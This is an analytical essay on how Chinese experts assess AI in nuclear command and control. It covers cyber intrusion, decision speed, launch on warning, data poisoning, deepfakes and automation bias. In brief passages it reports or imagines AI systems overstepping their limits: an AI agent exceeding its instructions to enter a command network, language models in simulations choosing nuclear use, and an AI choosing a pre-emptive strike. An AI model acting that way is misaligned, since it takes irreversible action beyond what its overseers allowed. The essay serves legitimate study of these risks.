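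An attacker still needs a way in, possibly through equipment suppliers, maintenance staff or shared services. In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks*, Fang Binxing, Shi Jinqiao and colleagues (2021) warn of highly realistic deception of staff and precisely targeted malicious code. They also foresee attacks that adapt to their surroundings or cooperate without human direction. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang calls for research into how weaknesses in private companies' systems could spread to nuclear facilities. Public infrastructure is another concern. In a 2026 paper, Jiang refers to the Chinese accusation in October 2025 that the United States had breached China's national time centre. Many communications networks need precise time signals to stay synchronised, so an intruder at the centre might disrupt those networks without entering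 them.

Sharing equipment with conventional forces makes nuclear command networks more vulnerable. Kania knew of no nuclear units connected to the PLA's integrated command platform in 2019, but saw signs that some supporting systems depended on one another. An American intruder trying to disrupt only a conventional missile brigade might therefore reach a system that a nuclear brigade needs, and Chinese officers could not easily tell that this was an accident.

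### Why a fast attack adds pressure

In 2021, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology argued that the speed of AI-enabled attacks could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. According to China Brief's summary of their article, such an attack could paralyse nuclear weapons systems before the victim could detect it, issue a warning and identify the attacker. They thought the danger was greatest for a country with a launch-on-warning policy.

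If Beijing lost contact with two missile bases during a confrontation over Taiwan, the cause might be a software fault, a spy who broke something by mistake, or the first stage of a disarming attack. If leaders thought the remaining links could fail within ten minutes, they might feel that they had to give an order now or lose the ability to give one. Chen Dongxiao of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies writes in a foreword to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021) that a state under cyberattack could feel pushed to escalate, or even to use nuclear weapons before it loses them.

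There are good reasons to doubt that leaders would respond to a cyberattack by launching nuclear weapons. A cyberattack destroys no warheads, and China's no-first-use policy forbids a nuclear response to it. Not knowing who attacked is also a reason to hold fire. More plausibly, leaders might move warheads to the launchers, send more forces out of their bases, or give commanders launch authority in advance in case the links fail. Each step would give up some of China's usual restraint and could look to Washington like preparation for a strike. The analysts' argument is therefore more convincing about escalation in general than about a sudden decision to fire.

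Third parties could exploit uncertainty about who is behind an attack. China Brief reports a Chinese concern that terrorists or other outsiders could use "smart intrusions" to set nuclear-armed countries against each other. A March 2026 collection from Tsinghua CISS on the misuse of AI by non-state groups starts from the observation that frontier models are changing how people gain technical skills and expert knowledge. A terrorist group would still find it very hard to enter an isolated command network, but it might cause alarm by breaking into a less protected system nearby and leaving traces that resembled an American operation.

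### Attack against repair

Some Chinese experts predict a race in which each side keeps finding weaknesses in the other's nuclear systems and fixing its own. AI would speed up both, though perhaps not equally.

If a command network had 200 exploitable flaws and the defender's AI found 95% of them, ten would remain. An attacker with the same tool and access would tend to miss those ten too, but one with a better tool, or just a different one, might find a few, and a single flaw may be enough. But the defender has the source code and the plans, can test a full copy of the system, and decides who may connect to it. The attacker usually has to get inside before learning much about the layout.

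The defender's main difficulty is repairing flaws. Engineers cannot rush a change into a system that carries nuclear orders, because a faulty repair could block a real order or let a false one through. If they need 30 days to test and install a fix, and an attacker who finds the same flaw at the same time needs two days to write an exploit, the network is exposed for 28 days. AI can shorten the search for flaws much more easily than it can shorten testing.

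An attacker planning a disarming strike, however, must meet a stricter standard. Cutting most of the links is not enough if one order can still reach a few mobile launchers, and the attacker cannot rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. This makes a cyberattack a poor foundation for a first strike and is the main reason to think that defence keeps the advantage. It may not reassure leaders in Beijing much. Chen warns in the foreword that any cyber incident involving nuclear weapons, even one that does little damage, could erode a state's confidence in its deterrent.

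According to China Brief, analysts writing in the *Journal of Intelligence* in 2021 recommended more redundancy in information networks, defences tailored to particular infrastructure, and a structure that outsiders would find harder to predict and map. Engineers could make mapping harder by changing network addresses, adding decoys or moving command posts, so that what an intruder has learned soon goes out of date. But the network's own technicians need an accurate map to repair it. Concealment can also backfire if an enemy that cannot distinguish nuclear links from conventional ones hits the nuclear ones by mistake.

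Backup routes, like satellites and radars, are useful only if they fail independently. Suppose an order can travel by three such routes, and an attack has a 30% chance of cutting each one. The chance of losing all three is 2.7%. If a single AI system manages the routes and reduces the chance of losing each to 20%, the chance of losing all three falls to 0.8%, as long as nobody tampers with the AI. But if an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over the AI and closing every route, the total risk rises to almost 6%, more than double the risk without AI. The AI reduces the overall risk only if the chance of a takeover is below about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a self-healing network needs at least one route that its software cannot close and that officers can operate by hand.

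### What AI agents change

The 2021 articles predate today's AI agents, which can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Recent Chinese assessments take this change seriously, though most concern cybersecurity in general. Chen Kai, Li Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity*, describe attacks that are growing stealthier and evolving quickly, and think this is changing how government, research institutes and companies work together. Li Mohan, Xu Yixiao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, focus on the defensive software. They want AI in critical infrastructure to withstand disturbances, resist attack, recover and improve afterwards. They complain that current evaluations lack realistic scenarios and that large models get too little attention. These gaps weaken the case for letting such models manage a nuclear network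 soon.

AI agents could also start a crisis that neither side intends. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites a growing number of incidents involving frontier AI systems as a reason for official talks. An agent that exceeded its instructions and entered a command network would look much like a deliberate attack. Jiang warned in September 2026 that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake that response for an attack and retaliate. The risk is greater if designers allow the defensive AI to pursue intruders into foreign computers. A defender can avoid much of this risk by limiting automatic responses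 to its own network.

Jiang proposes limiting cyberattacks against nuclear command and creating a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental or still under investigation. The Straits Times also reports that Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, has doubts about the existing military hotline. Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and Freeman expects that officials in Beijing could take days to agree on a reply. Automated systems could exchange many rounds of attack and response before anyone answered.

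## Does faster AI give leaders more time to decide, or less?

AI could give leaders more time to consider a reported attack before the missiles land, because officers could check the warning faster. It could also make leaders act sooner if each side expects the other to use its faster systems to strike first. Chinese writers make both arguments. The effect depends mainly on how long the missiles take to arrive and whether China's leaders think they have to fire before impact. AI would give them more time to decide if they could already launch before impact, but otherwise it could give them just enough time for a hurried choice.

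### The 90-second scenario

In the best-known estimate in this debate, two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing who studied AI in American nuclear decision-making wrote that the United States could shorten its decision process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes the sentence from a New York Times article of 23 November 2026 by Chris Buckley, who reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies.

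The figure is a forecast about a system the United States might build, and nobody has observed a nuclear decision that fast. 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of Buckley's article, calls it a hypothetical scenario. The fuller quotation in La Nouvelle Tribune, a French-language news site, refers to "AI and other technologies", so the researchers do not attribute the time saved to AI alone.

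Whether leaders gain time depends on which steps the 90 seconds include. If they include the president's own thinking, the president would have almost no chance to question the advice. If they cover only gathering data, checking it and preparing options, the president could receive a finished assessment 13 to 28 minutes sooner and spend that time on the decision. According to the French technology site Clubic, the change comes before the launch order. It cites Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, who expects people to keep making the decision while AI shapes the information they base it on.

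It is also unclear whether the American decision is to retaliate or to strike first. The baseline of 15 to 30 minutes is close to the flight times of long-range missiles, which suggests a president responding to an incoming attack. In that case a faster process should be calming, since it gives the president more time to think before the missiles arrive. But according to 聯合新聞網, the Chinese worry is that the United States could gain a strategic advantage and, in an extreme case, strike pre-emptively.

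Faster American decisions would give China less time before a launch, when its leaders might notice American preparations, telephone Washington or pull back a force that had caused alarm, though missile flight times would stay the same. Suppose China moves some launchers out of their bases as a precaution, and American officers need 20 minutes to assess the movement and advise the president. Beijing has those 20 minutes to explain itself. If the same process takes 90 seconds, an explanation will probably arrive too late to affect the advice.

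American officials want faster decisions. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials expect AI to speed up decisions and help orders arrive quickly and securely, though they insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. AI has already sped up decisions in conventional war. Akita (2026), in *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran*, describes AI-driven systems that did so during the American and Israeli attack on Iran, and reports a mission completed in just over ten minutes. This is only weak support for the nuclear scenario, because the commanders attacking Iran were choosing how to strike an enemy they had already decided to fight, whereas a president facing a nuclear warning would first have to establish whether an attack was under way.

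### An illustrative timeline

The same software can both relieve and create time pressure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China needs five minutes to detect a launch, ten to confirm that it is an attack, and five to send an order and fire its own missiles. Suppose AI then cuts confirmation to two minutes and changes nothing else.

| Step (illustrative minutes) | Without AI | With AI |
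|---|---|---|
| Detecting the launch | 5 | 5 |
| Confirming the attack | 10 | 2 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 |
| Left to decide if the missile flies for 30 minutes | 10 | 18 |
| Left to decide if it flies for 15 minutes | None | 3 |

With a 30-minute flight, the leaders gain eight minutes, which they could use to question the officers, call the other government or wait for another sensor reading. Supporters of AI screening have this benefit in mind.

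Without AI, the steps take 20 minutes, so China cannot launch before warheads with a 15-minute flight explode. Its leaders have to wait, and if the warning is false they will find out when nothing lands. With AI, the steps take 12 minutes, which leaves the leaders three minutes to make a choice they did not face before, between starting a nuclear war and risking the loss of part of their force.

An extra option need not do harm, since leaders can decline it, but they would have to do so under great pressure, perhaps with a general telling them that the missiles will be destroyed in three minutes. The option may even deter an attack, because an enemy could no longer count on destroying the missiles in China's silos before they could be launched. That benefit depends on the enemy believing that China's leaders might launch them.

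In this example, AI makes it newly possible to launch before impact only when the missile's flight lasts between 12 and 20 minutes. On longer flights, leaders could already launch in time and AI gives them eight more minutes to decide. On shorter ones, they still could not launch before impact. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post on disarming attacks, estimates that missiles from submarines near a country's coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Cutting confirmation to two minutes would not be enough against such an attack. The location of China's new silo fields gives them some protection. Kristensen and colleagues note that the fields lie deeper inland than nearly all of China's other bases for intercontinental missiles, so a missile from the sea would take longer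 to reach them than to reach a coastal target.

An opponent can also offset the time that AI saves. If the United States responded to faster Chinese warning by moving submarines closer to China, cutting the expected missile flight time from 30 minutes to 22, China's leaders would again have ten minutes to decide.

### What software cannot speed up

Some of the delay is physical. According to the Pentagon's latest annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), China's infrared satellites detect a launch after about 90 seconds, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. (These 90 seconds are unrelated to the forecast about American decisions.) Even perfect software could save only a few minutes at this stage.

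Confirmation may be harder to shorten than the example assumes. The Pentagon thinks China's large radars can probably corroborate the satellite alert. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, infers that China is building a dual-phenomenology system like the American and Russian ones. But a ground-based radar normally can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. A warhead detected 4,000 kilometres away and travelling at seven kilometres per second is less than ten minutes from impact. On a 30-minute flight, the radar would therefore confirm the attack after about 20 minutes, however quickly a computer processed the signal. If the order and the launch took five minutes, the leaders would have four or five minutes left to decide.

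Leaders could start deliberating earlier, on the satellite data alone. But to have close to the 18 minutes in the table after a confirmed warning, they would have to treat the satellite data as confirmation and give up the second check. Planners may be tempted to do this if AI seems to make one sensor reliable enough.

Keeping warheads in storage also limits how much faster AI could affect launch decisions. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that about 34 Chinese warheads are deployed and the rest are in storage. Crews cannot fire a stored warhead within minutes, even with warning. Kristensen and colleagues expect a nuclear attack on China to follow a period of rising tension, which would give crews time to mount warheads beforehand. Faster processing would therefore matter mainly in a serious crisis,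 after China had already raised its alert level.

### Launch on warning as a motive for AI

If China plans to absorb an attack and retaliate hours later, confirming the warning in two minutes instead of ten makes little difference. Under launch on warning, saving those eight minutes nearly doubles the time leaders have to decide in the 30-minute example. The China Brief survey concludes that China's move towards this posture gives Beijing a stronger reason to use AI to process warning data.

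The Pentagon assesses that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an early warning counterstrike capability, and will probably keep refining and practising it for the rest of the decade. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into western China. The Pentagon takes this as a sign that China can launch several silo missiles rapidly, as an early warning counterstrike would require. It also thinks China has probably loaded missiles into its new silos, and that they are very likely there to support such a counterstrike.

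Some Rocket Force units have also trained to make launch decisions within minutes. Kristensen and colleagues describe a November 2021 exercise in which a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to launch from where they were. Chinese reporting did not specify whether the battalion had a nuclear or a conventional role. Kristensen and colleagues regard such evidence as inconclusive, because China might want to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis without intending to fire on warning. The battalion had also been told that the attack was real, whereas in an actual crisis, confirming this would take up much of the time.

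Launch on warning seems to conflict with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, since a Chinese missile could explode before any enemy warhead had. Chinese strategists can reconcile the two by treating the enemy's launch as the first use, as the Academy of Military Sciences does in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. The book argues that China could fire once it had confirmed that nuclear missiles were on their way, and that doing so would be consistent with no first use. Official statements are less explicit. In its April 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the government promises a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack", which may or may not cover missiles still in flight.

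Launch on warning is consistent with China's no-first-use promise only if the warning is correct. If China fired because of a false alarm, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons, whatever its leaders had believed. The same could happen if it correctly detected a conventional missile, because an infrared satellite detects a rocket's exhaust but not the type of warhead it carries. A country that waits for an explosion learns whether the attack is real and whether it is nuclear. Under launch on warning, the promise is therefore only as reliable as the warning system, so China has a reason to want AI that is accurate as well as fast.

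Launch on warning makes faster processing more valuable, but faster processing may also encourage launch on warning by making it feasible against missiles with shorter flights, as in the 15-minute example. Planners who start out wanting a few extra minutes for their leaders could end up with a system that makes it practical to plan for firing before impact. Once a country has designed its silos, satellites and launch drills around that possibility, its leaders may find it hard to go back to waiting.

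### Escalation by expectation

Zhang Gaosheng argued in *The Paper*, a Chinese news outlet, in April 2025 that AI in NC3 would raise the risk of nuclear escalation. China Brief reports that he identifies several ways this could happen and connects his argument with miscalculation, weaknesses in the systems and unintended escalation. By his argument, keeping a person in charge of the final order would not remove the danger, because AI elsewhere in the system can still affect how a crisis develops.

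Speed could produce such escalation even if the software works correctly. Suppose two rivals each need 20 minutes to assess a crisis and order a strike. Each can spend ten minutes checking an alarming report, confident that the other is still assessing the crisis too. If both cut the process to two minutes, a ten-minute check gives the other side time to decide and launch. Even if neither government wants a war, each has a reason to act early because it fears that the other will.

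Ding and Jiang expect the spread of AI through American weapons to encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and crisis escalation, and so raise the risk of nuclear war between the United States and China. They blame Washington for letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones. American critics have similar worries about Beijing. Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025) reports Senate testimony by Marshall Billingslea, a former American arms control envoy, who said that China's move to launch on warning creates "a hair trigger kind of environment". Billingslea thought that AI could cause real problems there if people did not fully control it. Analysts in each country can point to the other's faster systems as a reason to speed up their own.

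A government that fears losing control of its forces may have to decide quickly even when no missile is in flight. In September 2026 the Singapore news site AsiaOne reported a warning from American and Chinese experts that AI could disrupt nuclear command or begin a military cyberattack. Either government might then have only minutes to judge whether the other was responsible. If it did not fear losing control of its forces, it could spend days investigating.

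The argument that faster AI leaves leaders less time to decide is weak because being able to strike in two minutes doesn't give a government a reason to do so. A government gains from striking first only if its attack would destroy most of the other side's weapons or save its own from destruction. If both sides expect to be able to retaliate after any attack, neither loses much by spending ten minutes checking a report.

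### The case for waiting

Some Chinese scholars would therefore deal with time pressure by protecting the weapons. In the 2018 Tsinghua report that Saalman summarises, Chen and Zhu argue that instability caused by AI is "not completely unsolvable" at the technical level. They give the example of a country that strengthens its silos to withstand a first strike, so that it can still retaliate. Its leaders need not launch in the three minutes that AI makes available, because they would still have missiles after the attack.

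The better a nuclear force can survive an attack, the more certainty its leaders can demand before firing, and the longer they can wait for it. As a rough example, if leaders think that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be nine times as bad as losing their silo missiles in a real attack, they should fire on warning only if they are more than 90% sure that the attack is real. If they also have enough mobile missiles in tunnels that losing the silos matters much less, a mistaken launch might be 99 times as bad as that loss. They should then fire only if they are more than 99% sure, and few warnings could justify that much confidence within minutes.

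China's nuclear expansion might reduce the pressure on its leaders even as its warning system gets faster. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal could make them less worried about survival and so less likely to overreact. Rocket Force troops also practise surviving a nuclear attack and then launching a counterattack, which fits a policy of waiting.

But missiles are useful for retaliation only if someone can order their launch. If the first warheads might kill the members of the Central Military Commission or cut their links to the launch units, waiting looks riskier even with hundreds of missiles in tunnels. Leaders could prepare for this by moving to separate command posts early in a crisis or by arranging who would take over. To be able to wait, they therefore need to protect the command system as well as the missiles. They also need to believe the missiles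 are safe, because a force that would in fact survive gives them little reassurance if they think American AI can find it.

Leaders who intend to wait can still use AI, but a system designed to give its best answer in two minutes may be a poor choice for a country that can take an hour. Software could instead spend an hour comparing satellite, radar and intelligence data, and officers could check its reasoning before anyone relied on it. Clubic makes a similar point about human control, which in a nuclear alert requires enough time to verify the AI's output.

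Governments can also save time without AI by telling each other about missile tests in advance. Officers who know the time and place of a launch beforehand can quickly recognise it as a test. China notified the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, though the Department of Defense reports that China did not notify Japan or the Philippines. According to Korda, the Pentagon sees no interest from Beijing in broader arms control talks, including talks on a regular system of launch notices between the two countries.

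## How could false data and misplaced trust in AI mislead leaders in a crisis?

False data can make a warning system report an attack that isn't happening or miss a real one. It can also persuade leaders that an attack is likely, so they believe a false alarm they would otherwise question. Chinese authors describe both dangers, and some add that commanders may trust a machine's assessment too much to catch the mistake. The best protection is a second source of warning that shares no sensors, software or training data with the first. Human review and software that detects forgeries help less when leaders have only minutes.

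### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening or classify real missiles as harmless. With a given sensor and model, engineers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose the software scores each signal from 0 to 100 and alerts officers at 80 or above. If engineers lower the threshold to 60, the system will catch more missiles with faint exhausts, but it will also raise more false alarms over sunlit clouds.

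Detection errors matter most under launch on warning, where a false alarm could start a nuclear war and an undetected attack could destroy missiles that planners had counted on firing.

Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives*, a 2018 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, drew on a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings about military AI and autonomy. According to Richter and Tom's summary, the Chinese authors, unlike American military analysts, were mainly looking for ways to avoid false negatives (missed attacks). China's smaller and more vulnerable arsenal could explain this.

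The finding may reflect the concerns of engineers more than those of leaders. The institutes in Saalman's sample include an armoured forces academy and a fibre-optics laboratory, and Saalman describes most of the research as methodical work on improving existing equipment. Researchers trying to help a sensor find more targets will naturally write about the ones it misses.

Chinese engineers also study what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom cite two papers on this, from 2019 and 2020, by Li Wenjie and colleagues, several of them at the Air Force Early Warning Academy. In 2021, Liu Hongliang, Chen Chao and Yue Kai proposed combining several scans of the same area. After a first signal, the software predicts where a moving object should appear next and raises an alarm only if later scans find it there. Random noise is unlikely to pass this test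 three times in a row, but a steady reflection that drifts across the sensor could pass it every time.

These remedies are all technical, and Richter and Tom found few Chinese proposals for political or procedural safeguards, which might slow the response to an attack. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* contains very little on false alarms, and a director at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that greater reliance on AI could cause more errors of both kinds.

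### Why one alarm proves little

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms when attacks are very rare. Suppose one suspicious signal in 10,000 comes from a real attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless signals. Among 10 million signals, 1,000 come from attacks, and the detector catches 990 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms come from real attacks.

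| Illustrative arrangement | Attacks reported (of 1,000) | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Two detectors relying on the same corrupted model | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 980 | About 1,000 | 49% |

A second detector helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first, but even a partial overlap in their false alarms removes much of the benefit. If only a tenth of one detector's false alarms also appear in the other, an alarm from both is as likely to be false as real.

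Requiring two types of sensor to agree means the system misses 20 attacks in 1,000 instead of ten. Planners who fear a missed attack more than a false alarm may find that hard to accept. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm rule requiring such agreement, though they admit that outsiders cannot be confident about this.

The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a real crisis raised the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a single detector's alarm would be right 91% of the time. But if false information made leaders believe the chance was 1 in 100 when it was still 1 in 10,000, they would feel 91% sure of an alarm that is right 9% of the time. Someone who wanted to cause a nuclear crisis might therefore only need to frighten the leaders and wait for an ordinary false alarm, without having to deceive a satellite.

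### Corrupting what a model learns and sees

Some errors can occur without enemy interference. A Chinese observer cited in China Brief fears that the shortage of training data could lead to failures in nuclear weapons systems. A classifier must still label a missile unlike those in its training data, and it may assign the closest match, perhaps a space rocket. That label may get a high score even if the fit is poor, because the score reflects how well the signal fits it compared with the other labels. The officer would then see a confident result when the model has the least relevant training data.

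A shortage of data also makes deliberate corruption easier. Fifty false examples are unlikely to change much in a training set of a million, but they make up a tenth of a set of 500. Su translates a warning, apparently from the 2021 article by Chen, Ge and Song, that opponents or third parties will try to "contaminate" training data so that an intelligence system misclassifies what it detects. This is data poisoning in the strict sense. An intruder could relabel recordings of one missile type as harmless rocket launches, and the model would miss that missile in a real attack. The system might still work perfectly in every peacetime test that did not include that missile.

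Poisoning infrared data from outside is difficult because an opponent would have to break into a closed archive or stage misleading launches at great expense. Public text and images are much easier to corrupt.

A 2021 article in the PLA's official newspaper described a related method that needs no access to the training data. According to China Brief, adversaries could reveal or hide information based on how much weight the model gives it. Suppose a Chinese model treats the movement of American tanker aircraft to Guam and the evacuation of embassy families as strong signs of war. Washington could do both as a bluff, or avoid both before a real attack. Human analysts fall for such tricks too, but they may disagree with one another. A model applies the same weights every time, so an opponent who works them out can deceive it repeatedly.

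Disguising launchers exploits the same weakness. The passage in Su warns that adversaries will hide their mobile launchers or change their design to deceive AI-based reconnaissance. A model that learned to recognise a vehicle by its outline may fail when the crew changes that outline with panels or netting. This problem affects American leaders more than Chinese ones, because China relies heavily on mobile missiles while American land-based nuclear missiles are in fixed silos. If an American system overlooked 30 disguised launchers, a president could think that a disarming strike would succeed. If it counted 30 decoys as real, the president might think that China was preparing to fire. In either case, China's own deception would have put it in danger.

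False data can also come from a military's own officers. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN summarises an article for War on the Rocks in which Lim, a professor of international relations in Japan, finds that China's military press often writes about distorted, incomplete or falsified data but hardly ever connects the problem with Xi's purges. Lim argues that officers who fear punishment may exaggerate their units' readiness, and that AI could then make the false figures look as if they had been confirmed automatically. In a crisis, the Central Military Commission might believe that more missiles were ready to retaliate than really were. It might then take greater risks early on and find the truth especially alarming. Better models would not solve this, because the report is already false before any software processes it.

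### Forged voices and automated propaganda

According to China Brief, Chinese experts writing in 2021 worried that someone could make a deepfake (a fake recording or video generated by AI) of a senior civilian or military leader and leak it to another country's intelligence service. They thought the fake could cause misperception and make a crisis less stable.

Intelligence officers may find a leaked secret recording more believable than a public one. Chinese intelligence might, for example, obtain an AI-generated recording of a call in which an American admiral orders submarines to prepare to fire. AI tools routinely used to condense intelligence would transcribe and translate the call, and an analyst would add one sentence from the transcript to a summary. Nobody reading that summary at the Central Military Commission could hear the odd pauses or background noise that might have revealed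 the forgery.

Like a cyberattack, a forged call alone would be more likely to lead China to raise its readiness than to fire. American forces might react if their satellites detected the change, and Chinese analysts might take that reaction as confirmation of the forged order.

The PLA is also interested in using such forgeries. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a study in which three Georgetown University researchers examined three years of the PLA's published purchase requests. In several, the PLA explicitly asks for deepfake technology. The researchers say the PLA regards AI-generated images, video and audio as effective tools for manipulating how adversaries understand a situation and make decisions in a conflict. This makes the Chinese warnings more credible, since the military is seeking the capability that its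 analysts fear. The same tools could also mislead an American president about China's nuclear intentions during a war over Taiwan.

Widespread forgery can also discredit genuine messages, so it can do harm even after its victims have learned to spot fakes. If the American president recorded a statement saying that a missile launch was only a test, Chinese officers who had already seen ten convincing fakes might ignore it.

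Automated propaganda affects leaders less directly. In the 2022 article that Su excerpts, Cai and Dai identify three ways AI could lead to misjudgement and conflict. One side may misread the purpose of an action by the other's AI system. Accidents or tampering may generate false signals. Algorithms and political bots may spread false information or manipulate a society, which could mislead decision-makers. For example, thousands of accounts might claim that American forces had killed Chinese sailors. Leaders could know that the story was false and still face a public demanding retaliation, while foreign analysts might take the anger as a sign that Beijing was preparing for war.

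### How one false report could grow

In a 2026 study, two Chinese military institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions all along the chain of command, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, which draws on the New York Times review of Chinese research. According to a fuller account in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, algorithms might amplify wrong or misleading data in a crisis, and commanders might then make disastrous decisions based on inaccurate automated assessments.

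Neither account names the institutes or explains how they reached their conclusion, so the study may rest on experiments, past cases or argument alone. Its connection with nuclear weapons is also uncertain, because 聯合新聞網 warns of a catastrophic misjudgement in nuclear decision-making, whereas Clubic and Al Bayan refer to military command in general. The study is good evidence that people inside the PLA share this worry, but it does not show how likely the failure is.

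Suppose an anonymous account posts a false claim that American bombers are loading nuclear weapons, and four news sites and bot accounts repeat it in different words. Software that collects open sources finds five reports and treats them as independent. If each report triples the odds of an attack, the five together multiply the odds by 243. The estimated chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 42, even though all five reports come from one false claim. If a detector like the one in the table then raised a false alarm, the system would calculate a 96% chance that the alarm was right.

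Each level of command could add to the error. For example, a duty officer might write that a nuclear attack is "possible". A summarising tool drops the qualification, and a decision-support system then ranks its options as if the attack were confirmed. When units respond by raising their alert level, the opponent does the same, and the sensors record real activity. Human staff can also come to treat a rumour as fact, but software does it faster, and if many headquarters use the same model, they will make the same mistake at about the same time.

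A real incident in spring 2026 resembles this chain. American military intelligence received an inaccurate report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Four sources told CNN that the military began planning to intercept the ship. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, makes the stronger claim that the military nearly attacked it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, thinks the technology industry has neglected the incident in favour of imaginary disasters.

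The incident shows that one false report can prompt military planning against a nuclear-armed country. It is weaker evidence about nuclear command, because officers planning to stop a ship have time to check the cargo manifest, watch the vessel and ask other agencies. They also need much less certainty than a president would before launching a missile.

### Too much trust or too little

Chinese authors disagree about how people will react to a machine whose reasoning they cannot follow. Wu, Shi and Xia expect people to distrust it, and think AI's unpredictability will make accidents and mistakes more likely. Other Chinese researchers warn that commanders may trust automated assessments too much in a crisis, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which also summarises the New York Times review. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

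Both reactions are plausible at different times. An officer may ignore a real warning after seeing 20 false alarms, or stop checking a system that has worked without error for five years. Under time pressure, accepting the system's answer is usually easier than finding evidence for a different judgement and defending it. Accepting it is also safer for the officer's career, because someone who passes on a wrong assessment can blame the system, while someone who overrules a correct one has no excuse. That is a strong reason not to object in a military that has recently purged many of its senior officers.

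Leaders may even prefer AI to their own officers. According to The Decoder, the Georgetown researchers believe that China's political and military leaders distrust their chain of command and fear being overwhelmed in a fast-moving conflict. The researchers describe AI decision systems as partly a remedy for the PLA's lack of combat experience, but inexperienced officers are the least able to notice when such a system is wrong. Shanahan warns of a similar problem in American nuclear command, where using AI throughout the system could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

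The false alarm of 1983 is the usual example of someone resisting a machine. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for a missile in flight and reported an attack at its highest confidence level. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he correctly reported a system malfunction instead. The Center thinks a report of an attack would almost certainly have led to retaliation, but nobody can know this, since senior officers might also have doubted the alarm.

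A modern system could make Petrov's decision harder. A model that combines satellite data with radar tracks, intercepted calls and news reports might report a sunlit cloud as a missile launch and give a persuasive explanation. In another article in Su's collection, Xu Jing, Wu Hao and Tang Chuan argued in 2021 that AI may be worse than people at distinguishing threats from faults in the system itself. Petrov had to make that same judgement, though the criticism is dated.

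Wu Xiaoning, Zhao Zhengrong and Bao Jiancai wrote in 2022 that people cannot fully trust AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, because a system that detected a chance to gain the upper hand might choose a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The King's College London simulations that AI Frontiers cites, in which language models nearly always resorted to nuclear weapons, lend some support to this distrust. But the simulations do not show that the models acted for the reason they give, and they do not measure automation bias. To measure that bias, researchers would have to give officers a false machine assessment and a short deadline, then compare their decisions with those of officers who had seen only the raw data.

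### Would the safeguards work in minutes?

The most commonly proposed safeguard against these dangers is to have a person review the machine's output. In the example with one detector, a reviewer who rejected half of the false alarms and no real ones would raise the chance that an alarm is right from 9% to only about 17%. To reach 91%, the reviewer would have to reject 99 out of 100 false alarms, which would be very hard with two minutes and no evidence beyond the model's own display.

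Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) reports concern that people lack the time and autonomy to assess AI recommendations in data-heavy tasks such as target selection. Reviewers do better if they see the original sensor readings, practise with deliberately wrong assessments and know that their superiors will not punish them for objecting. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* similarly argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape how people use AI more than the technology will.

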